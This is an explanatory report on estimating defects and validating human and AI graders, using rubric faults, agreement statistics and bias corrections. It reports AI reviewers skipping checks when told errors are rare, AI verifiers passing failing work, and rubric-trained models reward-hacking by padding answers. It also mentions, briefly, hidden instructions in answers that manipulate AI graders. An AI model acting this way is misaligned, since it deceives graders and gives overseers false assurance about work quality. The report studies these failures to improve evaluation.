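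Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments that tested remedies including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

AI reviewers can also put in less effort if they expect few errors. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed 40 financial briefs with nine figures each. The model could look up the correct figures one at a time in the companies' accounts. Twelve of the briefs (30%) contained one planted error each.

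When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked every figure and missed no errors. When Lijo told it that only 3% of the briefs had errors, it checked an average of about two of the nine figures per brief, and in 29 of the 40 briefs it checked none. Nine briefs still had a wrong figure after this review, which is 22.5% of all the briefs and three-quarters of those with a planted error.

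Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it was no worse at recognising errors. It was also following its instructions, which penalised each check and each error that got through. At a 3% error rate, skipping the checks gave a lower expected penalty.

Lijo repeated the test with an added instruction to treat claims about the author's past accuracy as unverified, but the model still missed seven of the 12 errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

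The experiment covered one model on one kind of task, and it did not test whether AI reviewers miss rare errors when the prompt doesn't state the error rate. But it shows that a sentence about the author's reliability can make a review ineffective. A team should test an AI reviewer with the exact prompt it uses in practice, and remove from that prompt any claim about accuracy that a recent audit doesn't support.

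### Estimating unfound defects from two reviewers

A team can also have two reviewers examine the same work separately and estimate how many defects remain, without planting any. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose reviewer A finds 24 defects and reviewer B finds 18, of which 12 are the same. A found 12 of B's 18, which suggests that A catches about two-thirds of all defects. If A's 24 are two-thirds of the total, there are 36. In general:

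total defects = (defects A found × defects B found) ÷ defects both found

Here the estimated total is 24 × 18 ÷ 12 = 36 defects. Between them the reviewers found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different defects, so about six remain unfound. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is rough with numbers this small, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the 30 already found to about 43.

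The formula assumes that A is no more likely to find a defect that B found than one that B missed. But reviewers often miss the same things, as the nurses who double-checked drugs did. Suppose the work also contains 14 omissions that neither reviewer would notice. The true total is then 50 defects, with 20 remaining, but the reviewers' counts don't change, so the formula still estimates a total of 36, with six remaining.

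The results from Zubeldia and colleagues show how large this error can be. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 125 of the 177 planted errors, and the AI agent Claude Code, given detailed instructions, found 108. The correlation between their results was only 0.27, which implies about 87 errors in common. The formula would estimate 125 × 108 ÷ 87, or about 155 errors in total. The two reviewers found about 146 different errors between them, so the team would expect nine more, when there were actually 31.

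That pair overlapped less than some others. Zubeldia and colleagues compared six reviewers and groups of reviewers, and the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so the formula would underestimate the total for every pair. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all miss the same errors. In Kumar and colleagues' test, none of the five models found anything in 19 of the 150 code changes.

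The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on the figures and B on the legal terms, they will find few of the same defects. With six shared defects instead of 12, the formula gives a total of 72. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom report the same one, so someone should confirm each defect before counting it.

When two similar reviewers each read everything, the team should treat the estimate of total defects as a minimum. Planted errors can help the team check how far off it is. If a team plants 40 errors and the formula estimates a total of 30 when applied only to those, it will probably underestimate the natural defects too.

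## Comparing human reviewers with automated graders

A team that pays people to review work may want to know whether an automated grader could replace or assist them. The usual test is to have a person and the grader judge the same items separately, then count the items that fall into each of the four combinations of verdicts. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 items.

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
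|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Person rejects | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The grader and the person agree on 900 of the 1,000 items, or 90%, but a grader that passed every item would agree with the person on 920. When most items pass, nearly all of the agreement comes from items that both pass. Here the grader rejected only 20 of the 80 items that the person rejected.

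### Cohen's kappa and AC1

The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The person passes 92% of items and the grader passes 94%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.92 × 0.94 = 86.5% of items and both would reject 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.5%, so they would agree on 87%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. Kappa is zero for the grader that passes everything.

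Researchers often describe kappa values with labels from Landis and Koch, who called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these cut-offs were arbitrary.

Kappa can also be low when two raters hardly ever differ. If nearly every item gets the same verdict, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements pull kappa down sharply. Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For pass-or-fail verdicts the estimate is:

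chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two pass rates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5. In the example, π is 93%, chance agreement is 13% and AC1 is 0.89.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable. Landis and Koch's labels do not suit AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applied both statistics to the same diagnoses of personality disorders and, for one pair of raters, found a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757.

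AC1 is a poor measure of whether a grader can find defects, because a grader that passes everything would score 0.91. A team should report the four counts alongside any coefficient.

### Why the direction of disagreement matters

If the person is right, the grader in the table passes 60 defective items and rejects 40 sound ones. Swapping the two numbers would leave both coefficients unchanged but would change the consequences, because a defective item that passes can reach a customer, while a rejected sound item usually just needs a second look.

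In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers pass bad work and how often they reject good work. For each task, one AI agent planned, another did the work and a third verified it. The verifier could read the requirements and the test logs but could not run anything itself. In 1,083 cases with both a verifier's verdict and a result from a fixed test script, the verifiers passed 49.4% of the submissions that the script failed and rejected only 6.6% of those that it passed. The share of failing submissions that verifiers passed ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash.

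In a separate test on 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that verifiers sometimes redirected or overwrote work that would have passed. A stricter model might have been a more useful verifier.

People were lenient too. In 17 sessions where one person worked with two AI agents, the person approved 16 results and the script passed four. The script may have failed some correct results, because the researchers could not fully recreate the original software environment. But half the sessions lasted three minutes or less, so some approvals were probably hasty.

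### METR's study of maintainers and tests

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes a benchmark's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests for tasks drawn from a set of 95. Five models wrote the code, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

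The maintainers said whether they would merge each change or request revisions, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them who or what had written the code. The maintainers could not run the usual checks on such old versions of the projects, so METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, since the AI systems had no instructions to write any.

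METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the most any author could expect and divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test-based score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts. The maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human-written ones.

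METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 changes, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 54% to 80%, which alone would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, because their projects already contained them. If so, both the 68% figure and the adjusted gap are too high.

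The maintainers could reject a change because it did not fix the problem, broke other code or had poor code quality. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more test-passing changes that failed to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models.

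METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked this by having maintainers review 31 failing changes covering 27 tasks, and found valid work in only one task (3.7%). The sample was small and not random, and one in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 18%. OpenAI's benchmark audits found that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict. If METR's tests wrongly failed more changes than this check found, the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions would be narrower.

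The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Because Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer, a strict maintainer would look the same in the data as a project with high standards.

Each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It also notes that the study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the models, and that newer models might do better.

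### Which rejections are defects

A change that doesn't fix the problem, or that breaks something else, is defective by almost any definition. Complaints about "code quality" are harder to classify. Duplicated logic that will slow down later work may be a defect, while dislike of a variable name is usually a preference.

According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers also assess whether a change fits the project's conventions and design, and acceptance depends partly on the contributor's reputation and earlier dealings with the community. If maintainers reject a change because they don't know the contributor, the rejection is not evidence of a fault in the work.

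METR's maintainers may have rejected some human-written changes because of preferences, inconsistent standards or real defects that the original reviewers missed. They judged the human-written changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, which suggests that many objections were minor.

A team can compare the grader with the human reviewer twice, once counting every rejection and once counting only those that name a broken requirement or a harm, as in an audit. If the gap between them mostly disappears in the second comparison, the grader is mainly missing the reviewers' preferences.

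Reviewers should not know whether a person or an AI system wrote the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, code changes that had passed automated tests. For all eight types of change, they were less willing when AI had written the code. For restructured code, 146 rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The changes were hypothetical, and a reviewer who asks for an explanation hasn't necessarily found a fault. But a grader that doesn't consider authorship would disagree with these reviewers even on identical code.

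### When experts disagree with each other

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training to judge 40 data analyses. The reviewers did not know that AI agents had produced the analyses. Three reviewers read a summary of each analysis and decided whether it contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the result.

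Agreement between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.30 on AC1, which Miao and colleagues chose over kappa because most analyses passed. Reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, so an AC1 of 0.30 means two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. At that pass rate, they would agree about 57% of the time by chance, so kappa would have been below 0.1.

An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, agreed with the majority of the three human reviewers on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%, AC1 = 0.52). A majority of three is a more stable standard than one person, so this result does not show that the AI judged better than the individual reviewers. The majority passed 31 analyses, so a reviewer that passed all 40 would have agreed with it more often than the AI did.

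Disagreement among people limits how well any grader can appear to perform. Suppose two reviewers are each right 85% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They would agree with each other on about 75% of items, and a grader that was always right would agree with each of them on only 85%. Before concluding that the grader is wrong, a team should have at least two people judge the same items and measure how often they agree. If they often disagree, a clearer definition of a defect will probably help more than a better grader.

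### Hiding earlier verdicts

Kim and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark's test script gave plausible verdicts. Three language models judged 285 finished attempts, first with the script's verdict in the prompt and then without it. The models' agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.74 with the verdict and 0.07 without it.

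| | Pass rate with the script's verdict shown | Pass rate with it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 14.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 13.7% | 9.5% |

The script passed 14.4% of the attempts. When the three models could see its verdict, their pass rates were all within a percentage point of that, so their agreement mostly measured how closely they followed the script. Kim and colleagues decided that neither version of the test could validate the script.

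Even in the hidden results, Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with the script less often than a judge that rejected every attempt would have. Haiku agreed on 82% of attempts and GPT-5.4 Mini on 83%, compared with about 86% for such a judge. The two models had similar pass rates, but kappa between them was only 0.27, so they often passed different attempts.

People may defer to an earlier verdict too. METR's maintainers may have been more lenient because they knew the changes had passed a grader. A team should record the human reviewer's verdict before showing them the grader's, and keep the reviewer's verdict out of the grader's prompt.

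### Correcting a grader's pass rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction, written for passed items instead of rejected ones, gives the share of items that are sound:

s = (q − b) ÷ (a − b)

Here q is the grader's pass rate, a is the share of sound items it passes, and b is the share of defective items it passes. Suppose a grader passes 80% of all items, 95% of sound ones and 30% of defective ones. The share of items that are sound is then (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. Of 1,000 items, about 769 are sound, and the grader passes 731 of them. It also passes 69 of the 231 defective ones, so about 9% of the 800 passed items are defective.

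The raw figure of 80% is close to 77% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If half the items were sound, the same grader would pass 62.5%, and if 95% were sound, it would pass about 92%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect grader generally overstates the quality of poor work and understates that of good work. The grader also understates improvement, because at these error rates a 10-point rise in the share of sound items raises the pass rate by only 6.5 points.

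Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for errors in estimating a and b from human-labelled items. If the team grades 1,000 items and estimates a and b from 100 sound items and 100 defective ones, the 95% interval for the 77% figure runs from about 70% to 85%. Grading a million items would narrow the interval only from about ±7.5 points to ±6.4, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

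The correction can fail if the team reuses error rates measured on another author's work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two language models' answers to biology questions. When Mistral Large graded the answers, a − b was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Applying one model's error rates to both could lead to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model. A team that switches to a new AI model should therefore measure its grader's error rates again on that model's work.

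### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require the grader's error rates. The grader judges every item, a person judges a random sample, and the team subtracts the average difference between them:

share sound = grader's pass rate on all items − (grader's pass rate in the sample − person's pass rate in the sample)

For example, suppose an automated grader passes 80% of 10,000 items. In a random sample of 200 of those items, the grader passes 160 and a human reviewer passes 154, so the grader's pass rate is 3 points higher. Subtracting those 3 points from 80% gives an estimate that 77% of all the items are sound.

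For the grader in the earlier example, the margin of error with 200 labels would be about 4.6 points. It would be 5.8 points using the 200 human verdicts alone and 6.3 with the Rogan–Gladen correction, so applying that correction would be worse than ignoring the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It also describes a refinement, PPI++, that gives the grader less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

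However, Lee and colleagues show that the method is biased if the human-labelled items came from a batch with a different share of sound work than the items the team wants to measure. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case if the grader's error rates haven't changed. Labelling a fresh random sample from the current batch avoids the problem.

### How many human labels a grader saves

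Choi and colleagues tested whether automated judges reduce the need for human labels. They had eight language models judge each other's answers to a multiple-choice test, making 56 pairs of judge and author. For each pair, they compared the number of labels needed to correct the judge's pass rate with the number needed to audit a random sample directly, at the same precision.

Using the judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none on a second test with questions about images. The comparison even favoured the judges, because it assumed unlimited automated verdicts and ignored the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

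Accurate judges did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of these questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The largest reduction in labels, about 31%, came from using GPT-5.5 to judge a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

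The fees for running the judge can cancel out the money saved by needing fewer human labels. Among the six successful pairs, using the judge was cheaper overall only if each human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none did better than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

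Both groups used the Rogan–Gladen correction for these comparisons, so their results don't rule out savings with other methods. In the prediction-powered example, 200 labels plus the grader gave an estimate as precise as about 320 labels alone. A team can run the same calculation on a small pilot before paying for a grader.

### Sampling disagreements and agreements

To find out whether the person or the grader was right, a team needs a more careful examiner who has not seen either verdict. The examiner can start with the disagreements, since one of the two must be wrong. In the 1,000-item example, suppose the examiner finds defects in 45 of the 60 items that only the person rejected, 10 of the 40 that only the grader rejected, and all 20 that both rejected. The person caught 65 of these 75 defective items (87%), and the grader caught 30 (40%).

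These catch rates are too high if any of the 880 items that both reviewers passed are defective. If 3% of them are, both reviewers missed another 26 defective items, and the catch rate falls to 64% for the person and 30% for the grader.

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) checked two graders of AI agents that use websites. One grader applied fixed rules to the website's records, and the other was a language model that also saw screenshots. A person labelled 120 attempts, drawn from all four combinations of the graders' verdicts, without seeing either verdict. The sample included extra disagreements, so the researchers weighted the results by the true size of each group.

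| Graders' verdicts | Attempts | Attempts checked | Successful according to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 3 |
| Only the language model passes | 187 | 36 | 34 |
| Only the rules pass | 81 | 24 | 19 |

After weighting, the language model was right on 92.2% of attempts and the rules on 88.9%. A second person agreed with the first on 93% of the attempts that neither marked as unsure. They agreed far more often than the reviewers of data analyses did, probably because it is easier to tell whether someone has completed a task on a website than to judge a data analysis.

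Of the 30 sampled attempts that both graders failed, three were successes, which scales up to about 226 wrongly failed attempts. This estimate is rough (95% interval about 80 to 580), but it is nearly as large as the total of 268 disagreements, so an audit of disagreements alone would have missed a large share of the errors. Finding no errors among 30 joint passes is also weak evidence, since up to 9.5% of all joint passes, or about 117 attempts, could still be wrong.

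Auditing the items on which the grader and the reviewer disagree is the quickest way to find where either goes wrong, so those items are the best place to look for improvements. But if a team wants to estimate the total number of defects in the 1,000-item example, Neyman allocation would assign about three-quarters of the audit to items that both passed, because there are so many of them.

The team in that example could examine all 100 disagreements, all 20 items that both the person and the grader rejected, and a random 300 of the 880 that both passed. If 9 of those 300 were defective, the 880 would probably contain between 14 and 49 defects, and the person's catch rate would be between about 52% and 73%.

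## Why work can pass a rubric and still be defective

A person and an automated grader applying the same incomplete rubric can agree on every item and still miss the same defects. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are defective, 8 of them only in ways the rubric doesn't cover. A reviewer who applies the rubric perfectly rejects the other 12, or 60% of the defective outputs. Of the 88 outputs that pass, 8 (9%) are defective.

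In such a case the catch rate is the product of two numbers:

catch rate = k × a

Here k is the share of defective items that break at least one criterion, and a is the share of those criterion-breaking items that the reviewer rejects. The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 outputs, 200 of them defective, assuming that the reviewer rejects no sound work.

| | k | a | Outputs passed | Escape rate |
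|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric, careful reviewer | 60% | 90% | 892 | 10.3% |
| Original rubric, perfect reviewer | 60% | 100% | 880 | 9.1% |
| Fuller rubric, careful reviewer | 80% | 90% | 856 | 6.5% |

Here, adding criteria for half of the omitted faults lowers the escape rate more than making the reviewer perfect.

An audit can miss the same defects. Auditors who applied the original rubric to the 88 passed outputs would find none of the 8 defects and report an escape rate of zero, so they need to use the owner's definition of a defect instead.

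### Faults that no criterion mentions

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example about a sales spreadsheet. A user asks for a Total column on one sheet and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric has three criteria: the column exists, each total equals the sum of its row, and no other sheet has changed. One attempt uses a formula for each total, while another calculates the same numbers and pastes them in.

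Both attempts satisfy the rubric, but one has pasted totals that will be wrong as soon as someone corrects a monthly figure. The defect has no visible effect on the day of the review. The rubric also looks complete until someone compares the two attempts and notices an important difference.

Hasanbeig and colleagues call this fault incompleteness, one of four in their classification.

| Fault in the rubric | Meaning | Likely effect |
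|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers | Defective work passes |
| Unfair | A criterion demands something that the task does not require or the input makes impossible | Sound work fails |
| Not checkable | The available evidence cannot settle whether the work meets a criterion | The verdict depends on who judges |
| Not discriminating | Every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion | The criterion does not help to tell attempts apart |

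A criterion that every attempt meets may still be worth keeping. A safety requirement doesn't become unnecessary because the last 50 items satisfied it.

A rubric can easily leave out requirements the user never stated, especially when a language model writes it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the missing rate. A model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so a response that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

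Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models on 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. The models chose the preferred response in 47% to 60% of pairs when using rubrics they had written themselves, and in 73% to 85% when using rubrics written by people. The researchers had selected pairs that were hard to judge, often because the worse response was longer or better formatted, so accuracy on ordinary work would probably be higher. But the same models judged the pairs in both conditions, so the difference is good evidence that a rubric's content matters.

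A test suite can have the same gaps as a written rubric, which is one reason maintainers rejected so much of the test-passing code in METR's study.

### Easy points that outweigh a serious fault

A rubric can include the right criterion and still let through work that fails it. The table shows an invented rubric for replies to billing questions, with a pass mark of 75. Reply A gives the wrong amount. Reply B gets all the facts right but has no greeting and doesn't follow the standard template.

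| Criterion | Points available | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct amount owed | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Correct due date | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Explains how to pay | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Answers the customer's question | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Plain language | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Greeting | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Standard template | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 80 |

Both replies pass, and the one that could cost the customer money scores higher. The reviewer marked every criterion correctly, so the error comes from adding up the points: those earned for a greeting and a template make up for those lost on a wrong amount.

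*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a Polish study in which something similar may have happened. An AI judge graded three judgments that language models had written for a professional exam in public procurement law. It had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave each judgment between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for "cardinal errors", mistakes serious enough to fail an answer on their own. The AI judge may also have misapplied some criteria, so adding up points might not explain the whole gap.

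The weights can also be in the wrong order. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics that experts had written for two AI benchmarks, one of professional tasks and one of command-line work. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 48 of the rubrics, the votes varied enough to compare with the weights. In 10 of those (21%), the correlation was negative, meaning that the panel tended to consider the more heavily weighted criteria less essential.

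GPT-5.5, a language model, simulated the panel of five experts and invented their profiles for each task. With only five votes per criterion, a slightly negative correlation could be due to chance. The 10 rubrics are therefore worth checking with human experts, but the study doesn't prove that their weights are wrong.

Aich and colleagues also calculated that a piece of work that failed one criterion most of the panel considered essential, but met every other criterion, could keep up to 95% of its score on average. This can happen even when the weights are in a sensible order, because each item in a long list carries little weight. With 20 equally weighted criteria, failing one lowers the score by 5%.

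### Criteria that graders cannot check or credit wrongly

In the spreadsheet example, a third attempt uses the right formulas but also changes the style of a heading on another sheet. The rubric doesn't allow changes to other sheets, but it doesn't specify whether formatting counts as a change, so two reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same file.

Defective work can pass a clearly worded rubric when the judge lacks the evidence to apply it. Hasanbeig and colleagues asked an AI judge to grade spreadsheets that AI agents had saved without the results of their formulas. In repeated gradings, the judge passed 43% to 52% of one agent's wrong spreadsheets. After the researchers recalculated the files so the judge could see the numbers, it passed 30% to 35%. The criteria were the same, so the improvement came from the better evidence.

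Reviewers should be able to record that they couldn't check a criterion. If a form offers only "yes" and "no", a reviewer who lacks evidence has to guess. Nagl recommends separate labels for four cases: the work fails the criterion, the criterion doesn't apply, the grader is unsure, or the check itself failed.

Graders can also credit a criterion that the work clearly does not meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which an AI judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. They used a language model to sort the mistakes into three types. The examples in the table are invented.

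| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning about a drug interaction, and the answer only recommends seeing a doctor |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a lower dose in kidney disease, and the answer only mentions kidney disease |

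The study's weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A better grader will therefore help, and clearer criteria might too. A team can split a multi-part criterion and ask the grader to quote the passage that meets each part. Quotations make mistaken credit easier to spot, though they don't prove that the work meets the criterion.

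### Work shaped to fit the rubric

People who know how a reviewer will score their work may concentrate on what earns points. In the opening example, authors who learned the rubric could fix all 12 outputs that break a criterion. The pass rate would rise from 88% to 100%, but the team would still use 8 defective outputs.

The clearest evidence that work can pass a rubric and still be defective comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI models. A model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge uses a rubric, the model gradually learns to do whatever earns points, whether or not that makes the answers better.

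Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They designed the experiment to separate a grader's errors from gaps in the rubric. To measure grader error, they had three stronger models grade the same answers with the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference in scores had to come from how the judges applied the criteria.

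When GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, graded the model during training, the scores it gave kept rising while those from three stronger models levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. In medicine, the share of these new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

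To look for gaps in the rubric, they then had the three strong models compare answers from the medical model before and after training with the better judge, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the strong models preferred the trained version's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same models preferred the untrained version's answers on 78.4%. The table shows how their ratings without the rubric, on scales from 1 to 7, changed after training.

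| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The same strong models made both sets of judgements, so a weak grader can't explain this reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues point to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. A model can therefore earn points by adding material and lose few for the mistakes that come with it.

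This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the rubrics. They also ran each version of the training only once, and the judges without the rubric were still language models, which might share a bias toward short answers.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar growth in grader error with another model, Qwen3-8B. They tested it on difficult medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score on the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The researchers suspected that the model was learning easy ways to satisfy criteria that recur across questions, such as "well-organized".

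One experiment left out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that no single shortcut always worked. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The training judge still overrated the science answers by about 30 points. A team could similarly vary which secondary criteria its reviewers check, but this would not help with faults that are not on the list.

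*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to adding up points. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics, and its score on detailed rubrics for individual cases rose from 26.6 to 32.1. They also scored it on criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. These covered whether the answer made the right decision for the patient, and the model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

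The incentive was visible before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the training score changed. Naming an extra checklist item, without any analysis, raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore omit the key advice, mention one more item and still score much higher.

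Training on a rubric does not always make answers worse. In the same study, two AI judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in creative writing. They disagreed almost completely in science. No clinicians judged the medical answers, so the size of the decline there is also uncertain.

AI-written work can also include text aimed at an AI grader. Nagl cites a test in which instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts on average. A team that uses such a grader should include a few items with hidden instructions among its planted errors.

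### Why agreement does not establish validity

Graders need a standard to be consistent. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six AI judges grade answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams under three conditions. He measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the judges are interchangeable and near 0 when the score depends on who graded.

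| What the judges received | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The judges also gave higher marks, by 7.4% of the full score, when they had neither the official answer nor the detailed criteria. Once they had the official answer, the detailed criteria made no measurable difference. On questions they could solve themselves, the judges could still tell good work from bad without the official answer. A team whose tasks have a known correct answer may gain more from giving judges that answer than from writing a longer list of criteria.

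Nagl reviewed studies of AI judges that grade legal answers and concluded that a rubric written for the specific task raises their agreement with human graders more than anything else does. A written rubric also lets someone who disputes a grade see which criterion decided it.

But graders can be consistent and still all be wrong. In the opening example, two people who applied the rubric perfectly would agree on all 100 outputs, with a kappa of 1, and both would miss the same 8 defects. Lin makes the same point about his judges. They were right at the extremes, giving blank answer sheets zero every time and official answers 99% of full marks on average, but no person marked the answers in between. The judges also gave the six AI writers nearly identical marks for essays, and without human marks Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish them.

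A rubric score is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. To test this, a team has to compare rubric scores with evidence that does not depend on the rubric. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison with AI agents that analysed data on gene activity in tissue samples. Each of the 24 tasks had a specific scientific conclusion that the researchers had reproduced from the data, and a fixed program checked whether the agent reached it. Four AI judges also scored 792 attempts with rubrics that described the important steps in each analysis.

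The judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93 between their scores, but the correlation between their average score and the program's verdict was only 0.24. Attempts that reached the wrong conclusion still averaged 45.8% on the rubric, compared with 72.2% for those that reached the right one. About 34% of the attempts in the top tenth by rubric score were right, so a team that accepted only those attempts would have had an escape rate of about 66%.

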